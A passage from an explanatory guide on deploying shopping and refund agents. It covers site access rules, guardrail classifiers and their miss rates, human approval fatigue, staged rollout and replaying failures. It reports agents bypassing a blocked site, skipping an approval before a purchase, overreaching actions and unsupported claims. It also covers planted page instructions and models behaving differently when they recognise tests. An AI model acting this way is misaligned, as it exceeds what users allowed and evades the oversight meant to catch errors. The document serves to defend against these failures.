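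ceLLMate protects the user by enforcing the user's limits, while the manifest protects the website by stating the website's limits. The manifest is voluntary, like robots.txt, which major search engines generally follow but programs that collect as much data as possible often don't. Marro and colleagues expect makers of commercial agents to comply because sites would otherwise block their agents. They built software for both agents and websites to show that the idea is workable, but they present no data on whether either would use it.

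To block only the agents that break its rules, a website has to recognize them. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in each request, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But a dishonest agent can leave the text out, and another program can copy it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, has agents sign their requests cryptographically, which makes an approved agent hard to impersonate. The protocol doesn't help a website detect an agent that sends no signature and pretends to be a person.

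### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, after asking Meta to exclude Amazon's site. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and could see customers' account pages and purchase histories. When Meta launched Muse earlier that month, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. That assurance doesn't address Amazon's objection, because an agent can read a purchase history without seeing either.

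Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising last year, according to Infostart, and needs people to see the ads. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents while offering its own, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). These interests don't disprove the security concerns. A manifest would let Amazon permit agents that identify themselves and stay on set pages, but it would not replace lost advertising revenue.

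### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, in November 2025. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorized access and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

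The central issue in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity argued that its own computers never entered Amazon's systems and compared the assistant to a browser's autofill. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Amazon answered that the assistant's actions are Perplexity's because its servers direct them.

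The court sided with Perplexity and held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. It added that a broader reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the judges limited the decision to the evidence before them and that websites may still use their terms of service and technical measures against agents. Amazon took such a measure less than seven weeks later, when it blocked Muse.

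The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon and proves correct, it could undermine the ruling, which relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

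The case is still open. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 a judge dismissed parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling therefore doesn't give agents a general right to use websites that have refused them, or settle the legal position of an agent that contacts a shop from its maker's servers.

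A maker of browser agents should therefore test what its agent does when a site refuses it access. The agent in Meng and colleagues' experiment found a way around a blocked route through a search engine, and an agent told to buy headphones might treat a refusal page as another obstacle to get around. The agent passes the test if it stops trying to get in and tells the user that the shop doesn't allow it.

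## Checking actions and messages before they take effect

A refund agent with a $50 limit can still issue an undeserved $45 refund, and a browser agent with a single-use card can still order the wrong headphones. Code often can't catch these mistakes because catching them requires understanding a complaint, a page or a message. A model-based check can do that, but it also makes mistakes. A deployer can run one on what the agent reads, on the actions it proposes and on its messages before it sends them.

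### Screening what the agent reads

Anthropic has trained detectors, which it calls probes, to look for planted instructions in the pages that Claude in Chrome reads. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting.

The probe doesn't remove the content it flags, so a false alarm does little harm. If the probe flags an ordinary returns form, the agent can still fill it in. But the protection depends on the model acting on the warning.

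Probes are designed to detect instructions, so they are of little use against a pre-selected warranty, a false product rating or a customer's lie about a cracked jar.

### Judging the proposed action

Claude in Chrome also has a classifier that reviews actions the agent is about to take, such as opening a new website or typing into a page. It compares each one with what the user originally asked for and blocks those that don't match. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses the same mechanism, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

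The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action, or the tools' results, which could contain instructions planted in a file or page. If a page tells the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the classifier can block that action because the user never asked for it.

Leaving out the results also hides useful facts from the classifier. If a customer writes "cancel my order" and the agent cancels order 4471, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got the number from her account or made it up.

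To save time, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its employees:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
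| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some actions that the filter was right to flag. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. One user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. The gym agent failed to make this distinction.

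When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason so that the agent can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

### Checking the message against its source

Before its agent sends a message, the shop can compare the draft with the policy and the order records:

1. The harness holds back the complete message, so the customer doesn't see it appear word by word.
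2. A model picks out each factual statement and promise.
3. The software finds the policy passage or record that should support each one.
4. Code compares sums, dates and order numbers. A model decides whether a policy passage supports a sentence.
5. The harness sends the message, or returns it to the agent with the mismatch marked.

Suppose the shop's policy reads: "Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery. We pay return postage only for faulty items." The table shows how the check might treat five sentences.

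| Draft sentence | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We have refunded $64 to your card." | The payment record shows the refund as pending | Held back |
| "You have 60 days to return it." | The policy allows 30 | Held back |
| "We'll pay the postage." | The policy covers faulty items only | Depends on whether the order record says the item was faulty |
| "The jar from the older model will fit." | None | Held back, or sent to a clerk |
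| "You can return the grinder within 30 days." | The policy allows 30 | Sent, although this customer has already used hers |

The last sentence shows the main weakness of this check. The number is right, but the message leaves out a condition that matters to this customer. Catching the omission would require judging whether the whole message gives her a correct idea of her rights, which is much harder than judging whether the policy supports a sentence.

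The check also depends on a source that is up to date and applies to the customer. If the shop has changed its returns period but not the policy document, the check will approve the old period and hold back the new one. If the search retrieves the rules for business customers, a private customer may get a wrong answer that sounds confident and matches the retrieved rules.

Some claims have no source. When Muse sent "Yep I'm here!", it had no apparent record of where the keyboard's seller was. A rule to hold back unsupported claims would have stopped that message. The same rule would also stop "I'm sorry about the jar" if it applied to every sentence, so the shop has to list the kinds of claim that need support, such as prices, payments, deadlines and promises.

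### Measured accuracy

For *WebGuard* (2025), Zheng, Liao and colleagues asked trained annotators to label 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk because the user can easily undo it, while sending an email or deleting an account is high-risk. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, correctly identified 20% of high-risk actions before the researchers trained it on these labels and 76% afterwards. Its overall accuracy rose from 37% to 80%.

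The trained model caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites of the kinds included in its training data, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out. It also classified some buttons by their labels. For example, it rated "Checkout" as high-risk even where the button only opened the next page.

WebGuard labels actions by their consequences, regardless of whether the user wants them. Placing an order is high-risk even if the user asked for exactly that order. A check trained on these labels can help decide when to ask the user, but it can't detect that the agent is ordering the wrong product.

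*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether model-based guardrails could recognize actions that went beyond the user's request. Each guardrail received the request, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to label the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guardrail tested, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but only half of the 58 from tasks with an added hazard. In one of these hazard tasks, the user asked the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also held other history that the agent was supposed to keep.

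The researchers then ran an agent on 45 tasks with such hazards. It finished 17 (37.8%) unsafely without the guardrail and 15 (33.3%) with it. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. A check that labels four in five actions correctly may therefore do little to improve the outcome of a whole task.

False alarms are easier to keep low. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared four guardrails on recorded steps from WASP, the prompt-injection benchmark. The guardrails wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 6.2% of safe steps. Their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 90.6%, with SafePred highest. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms by a newer guardrail and found that 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools. A refund tool is sensitive, so a shop should expect its guardrail to flag some ordinary refunds.

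### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A check with a recall of 76% and an assumed false-alarm rate of 5% would give these results:

- caught: 20 × 0.76 ≈ 15
- missed: 20 − 15 = 5
- harmless actions stopped: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Of the 1,000 actions, the check stops 64, and fewer than a quarter of those are harmful. If only 2 of the 1,000 were harmful, the check would still stop about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false. A low false-alarm rate therefore matters more when the agent takes fewer harmful actions.

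Anthropic's figures show the choice a deployer faces. The table applies them to the same 1,000 actions.

| Check | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% recall, 5% false alarms | 15 | 5 | 49 |
| Anthropic's quick filter alone | 19 | 1 | 83 |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 17 | 3 | 4 |

The quick filter alone would suit a shop where a missed action is very expensive and a clerk has time to check about 100 alarms. Most shops would prefer both stages. However, Anthropic's rates come from programming, and WebGuard's recall is for consequential actions rather than harmful ones. OSGuard suggests that harmful actions are harder to recognize. A shop therefore needs to measure both rates on its own agent's actions.

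### Harm that a single action doesn't show

Whether clicking "Place order" is harmful depends on the state of the page. The basket may contain a warranty that the shop added, or the delivery address may be an old one. A classifier that receives the user's request and the click, but not the page, can't detect either problem. Giving it the page would help it detect the added warranty, but would also expose it to any instructions planted on the page.

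Checks on an action also need to consider earlier steps. Suppose an agent sends a gift to a customer's friend and saves the friend's address as the default. A week later it orders headphones for the customer, and they go to the friend. Both actions looked reasonable when the agent took them. A running total can catch harm that adds up in money, such as repeated small refunds, but it would not catch this mistake. In *StepGuard*, risks that spread over several steps accounted for 17.5% of the 268 misses.

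SafePred tries to predict harm before an agent acts. Its guardrail model receives the current page, the proposed action, the plan and up to seven recent steps. It then describes the action's likely immediate and later effects and compares them with the rules. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes log files, which looks like tidying up but leaves no record for a later audit.

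HarmonyGuard assesses only the current step. On tasks with delayed risks, it left the share of runs that followed the rules unchanged at 93.2% and cut the share of completed tasks from 22.7% to 6.8%. With SafePred, every run followed the rules. This is only weak evidence that looking ahead helps, because the unprotected agent left little room for improvement and a language model judged which runs had complied.

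*DreamGuard* (2026) updates its estimate of risk as the task proceeds. On one benchmark, it intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3% of cases. When the researchers attached it to a working agent based on GPT-5.1, the agent had a safety rate of 72.9%, the best of the guardrails they compared, and scored 90.4% for useful work. The two safety figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is closer to what a deployer would experience.

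### Checking the state before and after each action

Another approach is to divide the task into very small steps and check the page around each one. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes an agent built this way to screen papers submitted to a scientific journal. To log in, for example, the agent confirms that the page has a username field, types the name, then reads the field to confirm that the name is correct. If either check fails, the agent stops and records the error.

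The same method could work for an order of Larch 3 headphones at $129:

| | Check |
|---|---|
| Before | The basket contains one Larch 3 and nothing else. The total is $129, and the address is the customer's current one. |
| Action | Click "Place order". |
| After | A confirmation page shows an order number and a total of $129. |
| If the second check fails | Look in the order history. Do not click again. |

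A check before the purchase can prevent a wrong order because it examines the basket as well as the click. A check afterwards can detect a changed total while the customer still has time to cancel. It also stops the agent from taking further steps that depend on a failed one.

Michelson and colleagues ran their agent on the journal's live site and reviewed its first 91 decisions, of which 82 were correct. Some errors came from resubmitted papers that opened with a list of changes instead of the usual first page. In others, the agent judged the quality of authors' answers, although its instructions were to check only that they existed. Checking the page state doesn't correct that kind of error, because the agent was on the right page and had read the right text.

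For comparison, the researchers gave Perplexity's Comet browser the whole task in one prompt on a copy of the site. In one of three runs, Comet made up web addresses six times and tried to contact an API once. An agent with an editor's login could do real damage that way. The comparison is too small to measure how much safer the small steps are, and the researchers present it only as an illustration. They also didn't test their own agent with the checks removed.

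The method has other limits. Somebody has to write the steps in advance, which is practical for a task a business repeats every day but not for everything a customer might ask a browser agent to do. A language model carries out the checks, so it may misread the page. The steps also cover only what the agent should do, and Michelson and colleagues plan to add explicit prohibitions. For now, a person makes the final decision on every paper.

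### Why two similar checks don't multiply their protection

The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied only if the checks make their mistakes independently. In that case, if each check misses 24% of harmful actions, both will miss about 6% (0.24 × 0.24), or about one of the 20 harmful actions.

Suppose instead that both checks tend to miss the same actions. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 12% of harmful actions get through, or two or three of the 20. If it misses all of them, five get through, the same as with the first check alone.

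Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models improved. Using another company's model to check the agent may therefore help less than a deployer would expect. In OSGuard's live test, the agent ran on a Claude model and the guardrail on Gemini, yet the guardrail also missed most of the hazards that misled the agent.

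A different type of model may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions. When one of the specialized models was confidently wrong, the language models repeated nearly all of its errors. The researchers could not determine the cause, though flaws in the human labels may explain part of the agreement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) concludes that several model judges that agree provide less evidence than their number suggests.

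A second check adds more protection if it uses different information from the first. Claude's probes examine the page, while the classifier checks the request and the action but not the page. To succeed, a planted instruction has to get past the probes and also produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. Anthropic argues that doing both is much harder than doing either. If the agent oversteps without being attacked, the probes have nothing to detect, so only the classifier can catch it.

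Ordinary code makes an even better second check, because code that checks the amount in the refund tool doesn't fail for the same reasons a model does. The shop can measure what a second check adds by running both checks on the same harmful actions and counting how many get past both.

### Which actions need a person

Some actions need a person's approval even if every automatic check passes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever is forbidden, then allows whatever is low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. It classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Applied to the examples so far, the result might be:

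| Action | Can it be undone? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Refund up to $50 | Not easily, but the loss is small | Allow within the tool's limits |
| Refund above $50 | Not easily | A clerk approves |
| Order headphones | Usually, before dispatch | The customer approves the item and total |
| Book a non-refundable stay | No | The customer approves the price and terms |
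| Send a home address to a stranger | No | The customer approves each time |
| Cancel another customer's booking | Perhaps not | Block |

Code should trigger the request for approval, as it does in the refund tool, so that the agent can't skip it as Operator did when it bought the eggs. In a browser, code can do this if it recognizes the web request that places an order. Otherwise a classifier has to recognize the order button, and if it misses the button, the purchase goes through without approval.

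The person also needs enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or mishandled files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. "Allow Claude to click?" would be just as unhelpful to a shopper. A shopping prompt should give the exact product, the total, the seller, the delivery address and whether the customer can cancel. Code should take these details from the basket, because a model that has confused two products may accurately describe the wrong one.

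A clerk who approves refunds needs the history as well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and states their combined consequence. The shop's screen might show, "This would be the fourth refund to this customer this week, $196 in total." The clerk could work that out from a log, but probably wouldn't for every request.

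*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found in interviews with software practitioners that showing an agent's reasoning helps only if people can keep up with it. One participant said that following the agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, compared with an earlier figure of 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to some requests, although in many of those cases they may only want changes to the plan.

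In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a programming task, and one permission prompt per session was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

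The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace manual approval with auto mode. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline during a session is what habitual clicking would produce. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

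Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

If an automatic check passes its alarms to a person who is inattentive, many of the harmful actions it catches can still go ahead. In the example of 1,000 actions, the check caught 15 harmful ones. If the user refused only 13.6% of those, about two would be stopped and 13 would go ahead. People might do better with 64 alarms, almost a quarter of them justified, than with 1,000 prompts, only 2% of them justified, but the shop shouldn't assume that they will.

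People who supervise browser agents catch some problems. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, so some of the benefit came from leaving tasks unfinished. They also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, where they might have missed a better offer or an unfavourable condition. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe lapses in their attention but often didn't recognize them as they happened.

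Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 file incidents. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" widens what the user trusts without telling them. This happened to the keyboard seller, whose permission to send messages also let Muse arrange a pickup.

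A standing permission is safer if it names the action, sets a limit and expires. A permission such as "Reply to questions about this keyboard until Friday, but don't accept offers or share my address" would have spared the seller most of the prompts without letting Muse invite a buyer. Software has to enforce those limits, or they are only another instruction to the model. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends standing permissions broad enough to run any program, so the commands they would have allowed still go to the classifier.

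The shop can test its clerks as it tests its agent. It can occasionally add fake refund requests that the clerks should refuse, with no real money attached, and record how many they catch. If the clerks approve most of the fake requests, the shop should give them fewer requests to review and show the reason for each one more clearly. Until the results improve, it shouldn't count the clerks' approval as a safeguard when deciding how much the agent may refund.

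## Releasing in stages and finding the cause of a failure

Real customers will send complaints that the tests didn't cover, so the shop should start by having the agent make suggestions that clerks accept or reject, then raise its limits in steps. If a refund still goes wrong, a good record lets the shop investigate without seeing inside the model.

### From suggestions to larger refunds

The evidence needed for each step depends on the largest refund the agent may pay alone. Suppose, as before, that the shop accepts losing $200 a day over 10,000 conversations. If every wrong refund costs the full limit, a $10 limit allows 20 wrong refunds a day, a rate of 0.2%. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 1,500 conversations without a wrong refund to show that the rate is no higher than that. A $50 limit allows four wrong refunds a day and requires about 7,500 such conversations, and a $100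 limit allows two and requires about 15,000.

| Stage | Refunds the agent pays alone | Evidence for the next stage | Event that reverses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | None | 1,500 conversations with no wrong proposal up to $10 | A wrong proposal restarts the count |
| Small sums | Up to $10 | 7,500 with no wrong refund or proposal up to $50 | A refund on another customer's order, a skipped approval, or estimated losses above $200 in a day |
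| Ordinary sums | Up to $50 | 15,000 with no wrong refund or proposal up to $100 | The same events, or a sudden rise in refunds just under $50 |
| Wider limit | Up to $100 | No further stage, but checks continue | The same events, with $100 as the limit |

In the first stage, the shop scores the agent's proposals, so a bad refund counts as a mistake even if a clerk stops it. Clerks may simply agree with a proposal they have seen, so in a random sample of cases they should decide before they see the proposal.

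Once the agent pays refunds on its own, the shop can't rely on complaints to find mistakes, because few customers report money they shouldn't have received. Clerks have to check the refunds afterwards, and only conversations they have checked count towards the next stage. How the agent handles small refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle larger ones, so the count must also include enough of its proposals for refunds above the current limit, which clerks still approve or reject.

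A single refund on another customer's order is enough to reverse a step, because the refund tool should have made such a refund impossible. An undeserved $8 refund is an expected cost, and only the total of such refunds matters. The refund limit is a setting in the tool, so software can lower it as soon as one of these events occurs.

Hsu and colleagues propose similar tiers for banks, from agents that only make suggestions to agents that act without waiting for approval. They assign the tier partly from the approval log. An agent whose reviewers accept proposals by reflex goes in a more autonomous tier, even though its software still asks for approval. They add that an agent acting alone can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person, provided its developers have tested its ability to stop safely.

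### Changes that void earlier tests

The shop decides when to edit its prompt or add a tool, so it can schedule new tests for those changes. Other changes may arrive without warning. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a supplier's new model version or an updated document the model consults can alter behaviour without any change to the company's code.

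A redesigned website can have the same effect on a browser agent. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on several versions of the same sites and calculates a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent achieves on some versions but not others. Some flips may be due to chance, since agents' results also vary on unchanged sites, but a high rate is a reason to retest after a redesign.

*AI Assurance* (2026) reports that suppliers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release and don't always announce updates, and it advises companies to treat a change of model as a new release. A version number only partly protects against such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model services for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible first words of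 the reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers looked for unusually large shifts in the averages.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. None of OpenAI's 19 services changed by this measure, while 34 of the 37 changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable. No supplier they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service. It can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether refunds are affected, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the tests.

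When the shop reruns the complaints, it should compare the result for each one as well as the average. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a hard coding set, while changing the model changed 26%. Pass rates moved less because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The shop therefore also needs to rerun the old version to see how many results change by chance.

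*RADE* (2026) defines drift as the probability that two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

drift = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

The paper recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Some drift may be an improvement, so a person has to inspect the changed cases. The measure also does not detect a refund that changes from $46 to $64, because it records outcomes only as types of response, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or acting.

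The shop can't save much work by rerunning only the complaints whose answers seem likely to break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no warning sign, including the old model's low confidence, reliably predicted across different types of task which answers an update would break.

Old logs are no substitute either, because a new model may take steps that the old one never tried. *The Replay Gap* (2026) switched models partway through software tasks. Five outcomes changed after a switch, and none changed in 359 comparison runs with the same model. The agents solved very few tasks in either case, so this is weak evidence of how often outcomes change. It does show that the old model's logs can miss such changes.

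If the agent remembers earlier sessions, the shop should test the new model with and without those histories. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a small model gained about 35 percentage points on one task when it inherited a larger model's history. The larger model also picked up habits from the smaller one and verified less. Until it finishes testing, the shop can keep the old version in service, if the supplier still offers it, and let the new one make suggestions on the same complaints.

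### When a model recognizes a test

A test can also mislead the shop if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. Models can often tell when they are being tested, and larger models do so more often, according to research reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

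A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Among the studies in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, which shows that such a change is possible. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they wrote that they were being tested. Neither study measured how often recognising a test changes a customer-service agent's behaviour.

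The shop can remove obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named Test User or an order numbered 0001. It can also compare the agent's test results with its proposals for real complaints during the suggestions stage. If wrong proposals are much more common with real customers, the tests don't predict well how the agent handles real complaints. The model may have recognized the tests, or the test complaints may have been too easy.

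### Recording and replaying a failure

To investigate a wrong refund, the shop has to rebuild the situation in which the agent paid it. For each conversation, the harness should save:

- the complete text sent to the model at each step, including the policy, the customer's messages and the tool results
- every reply and tool call, with its time
- every guardrail's verdict and every clerk's approval
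- the versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, with settings such as temperature
- the order, refund and login records as they stood before the agent acted

This record shows what happened but seldom shows why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that an investigator can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. To find out, the investigator has to restore an earlier state, change one thing the agent sees and let the agent continue.

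Restoring the state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from the copies with a fixed program instead of a model. The copies matched the originals in every recorded field, but they behaved differently from the live run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed. Saving that position too eliminated all the differences. The faulty copies had always behaved identically to one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

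*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised that to 68. Most of the original mismatches were harmless differences in text, such as login expiry times, but in four cases the output and test result matched while the database did not. Before changing anything, the shop should therefore replay the recorded tool calls as they are and compare the database as well as the messages.

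The shop may be unable to replay the model's behavior exactly through a supplier's interface, because identical requests can produce different replies. It can instead run the same case many times and compare how often the agent fails with and without each change. It should do this soon after the failure, while the supplier still offers the same model.

### One wrong refund, replayed

Suppose a customer buys a milk frother for $38. Ten days after delivery, she writes to complain that it isn't what she wanted. The agent refunds her immediately and she keeps the frother, although the shop intends to refund unwanted items only after customers return them. The agent's prompt contains this policy: "If a customer is unhappy with an item, refund it promptly."

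The investigator restores the state from just before the refund call and lets the agent continue from there 50 times. She then changes one element, runs 50 more replays, and changes it back before moving on to the next element.

| Change | Wrong refunds in 50 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Remove the signs of annoyance from the customer's message | 13 |
| Remove an earlier order from the customer's history | 12 |
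| Reword the policy sentence without changing its meaning | 15 |
| Replace it with "Refund faulty items at once, and unwanted items only after the warehouse receives them" | 1 |

The agent acted correctly in 36 replays with nothing changed, so an investigator who tried only once would probably not have reproduced the fault. The counts of 12, 13 and 15 could easily differ from 14 by chance. If the new sentence made no difference, a gap as large as 14 to 1 would occur less than once in 2,000 such comparisons. The harmless rewording shows that the new sentence helped because of its meaning, not just because something was edited.

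The replays show that the old sentence made a wrong refund much more likely. They don't explain why this run failed when most replays succeeded, beyond the model's random variation. With one failure in 50, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%, so the new sentence still needs testing on more complaints like this one and on the complete test set, in case the agent now makes customers with faulty items wait.

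Starting just before the decision keeps unrelated differences out of the comparison. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this method and edits only what the model sees at that point. However, the conversation still contains messages the agent wrote under the old policy, so the investigator should also run the whole conversation from the start, with a simulated customer, to measure the full effect of the new sentence.

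In a longer task, she may not know which step to examine. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. That test can mislead when an agent varies between runs. The agent in the frother case succeeds in 36 of 50 replays with no step changed, so almost any replacement would appear to work. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead measures how much changing a step shifts the distribution of outcomes, though its validation uses synthetic cases.

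*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests repairs to failed agent runs in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. For each of 62 failed runs, a second model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. To control for luck, the paper subtracts the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. Its lead over the other models could be due to chance, and for five of the runs, no model found a repair that worked. A strong model did 17.1 points worse when it had to intervene at the last step. The final wrong action is therefore often the wrong place to look for a repair, but the step where a repair works is not necessarily the earliest cause of the failure.

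### Three questions about a failure

Replaying the model's decision answers only one of the questions the shop should ask about the frother.

| Question | Where the shop looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model propose the refund? | Replays with one change at a time | The policy sentence didn't separate unwanted items from faulty ones |
| Why did the system pay it? | The refund tool's code and the log of its checks | The tool checked the owner, date and amount, but not whether the item had come back |
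| Why did testing miss it? | The test cases and the grader | In every test with an unwanted item, the warehouse had already received it |

The model's opacity mainly makes it hard to explain why the model proposed the refund. Nobody may be able to trace how its weights turned "unhappy" and "promptly" into a tool call. But the shop could find the missing check and the incomplete test cases in files it controls, without running the model. Likewise, Instagram's account recovery lacked an ownership check regardless of what the assistant's model computed.

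The refund tool should have had a rule that stopped the payment. The tool could refuse to refund an unreturned item unless the customer has pressed a "faulty" button, so the model can't supply the reason. A dishonest customer could still press the button, but the agent could no longer make this mistake alone. The new sentence reduced the failures, but one replay still went wrong, so the shop should add the check as well.

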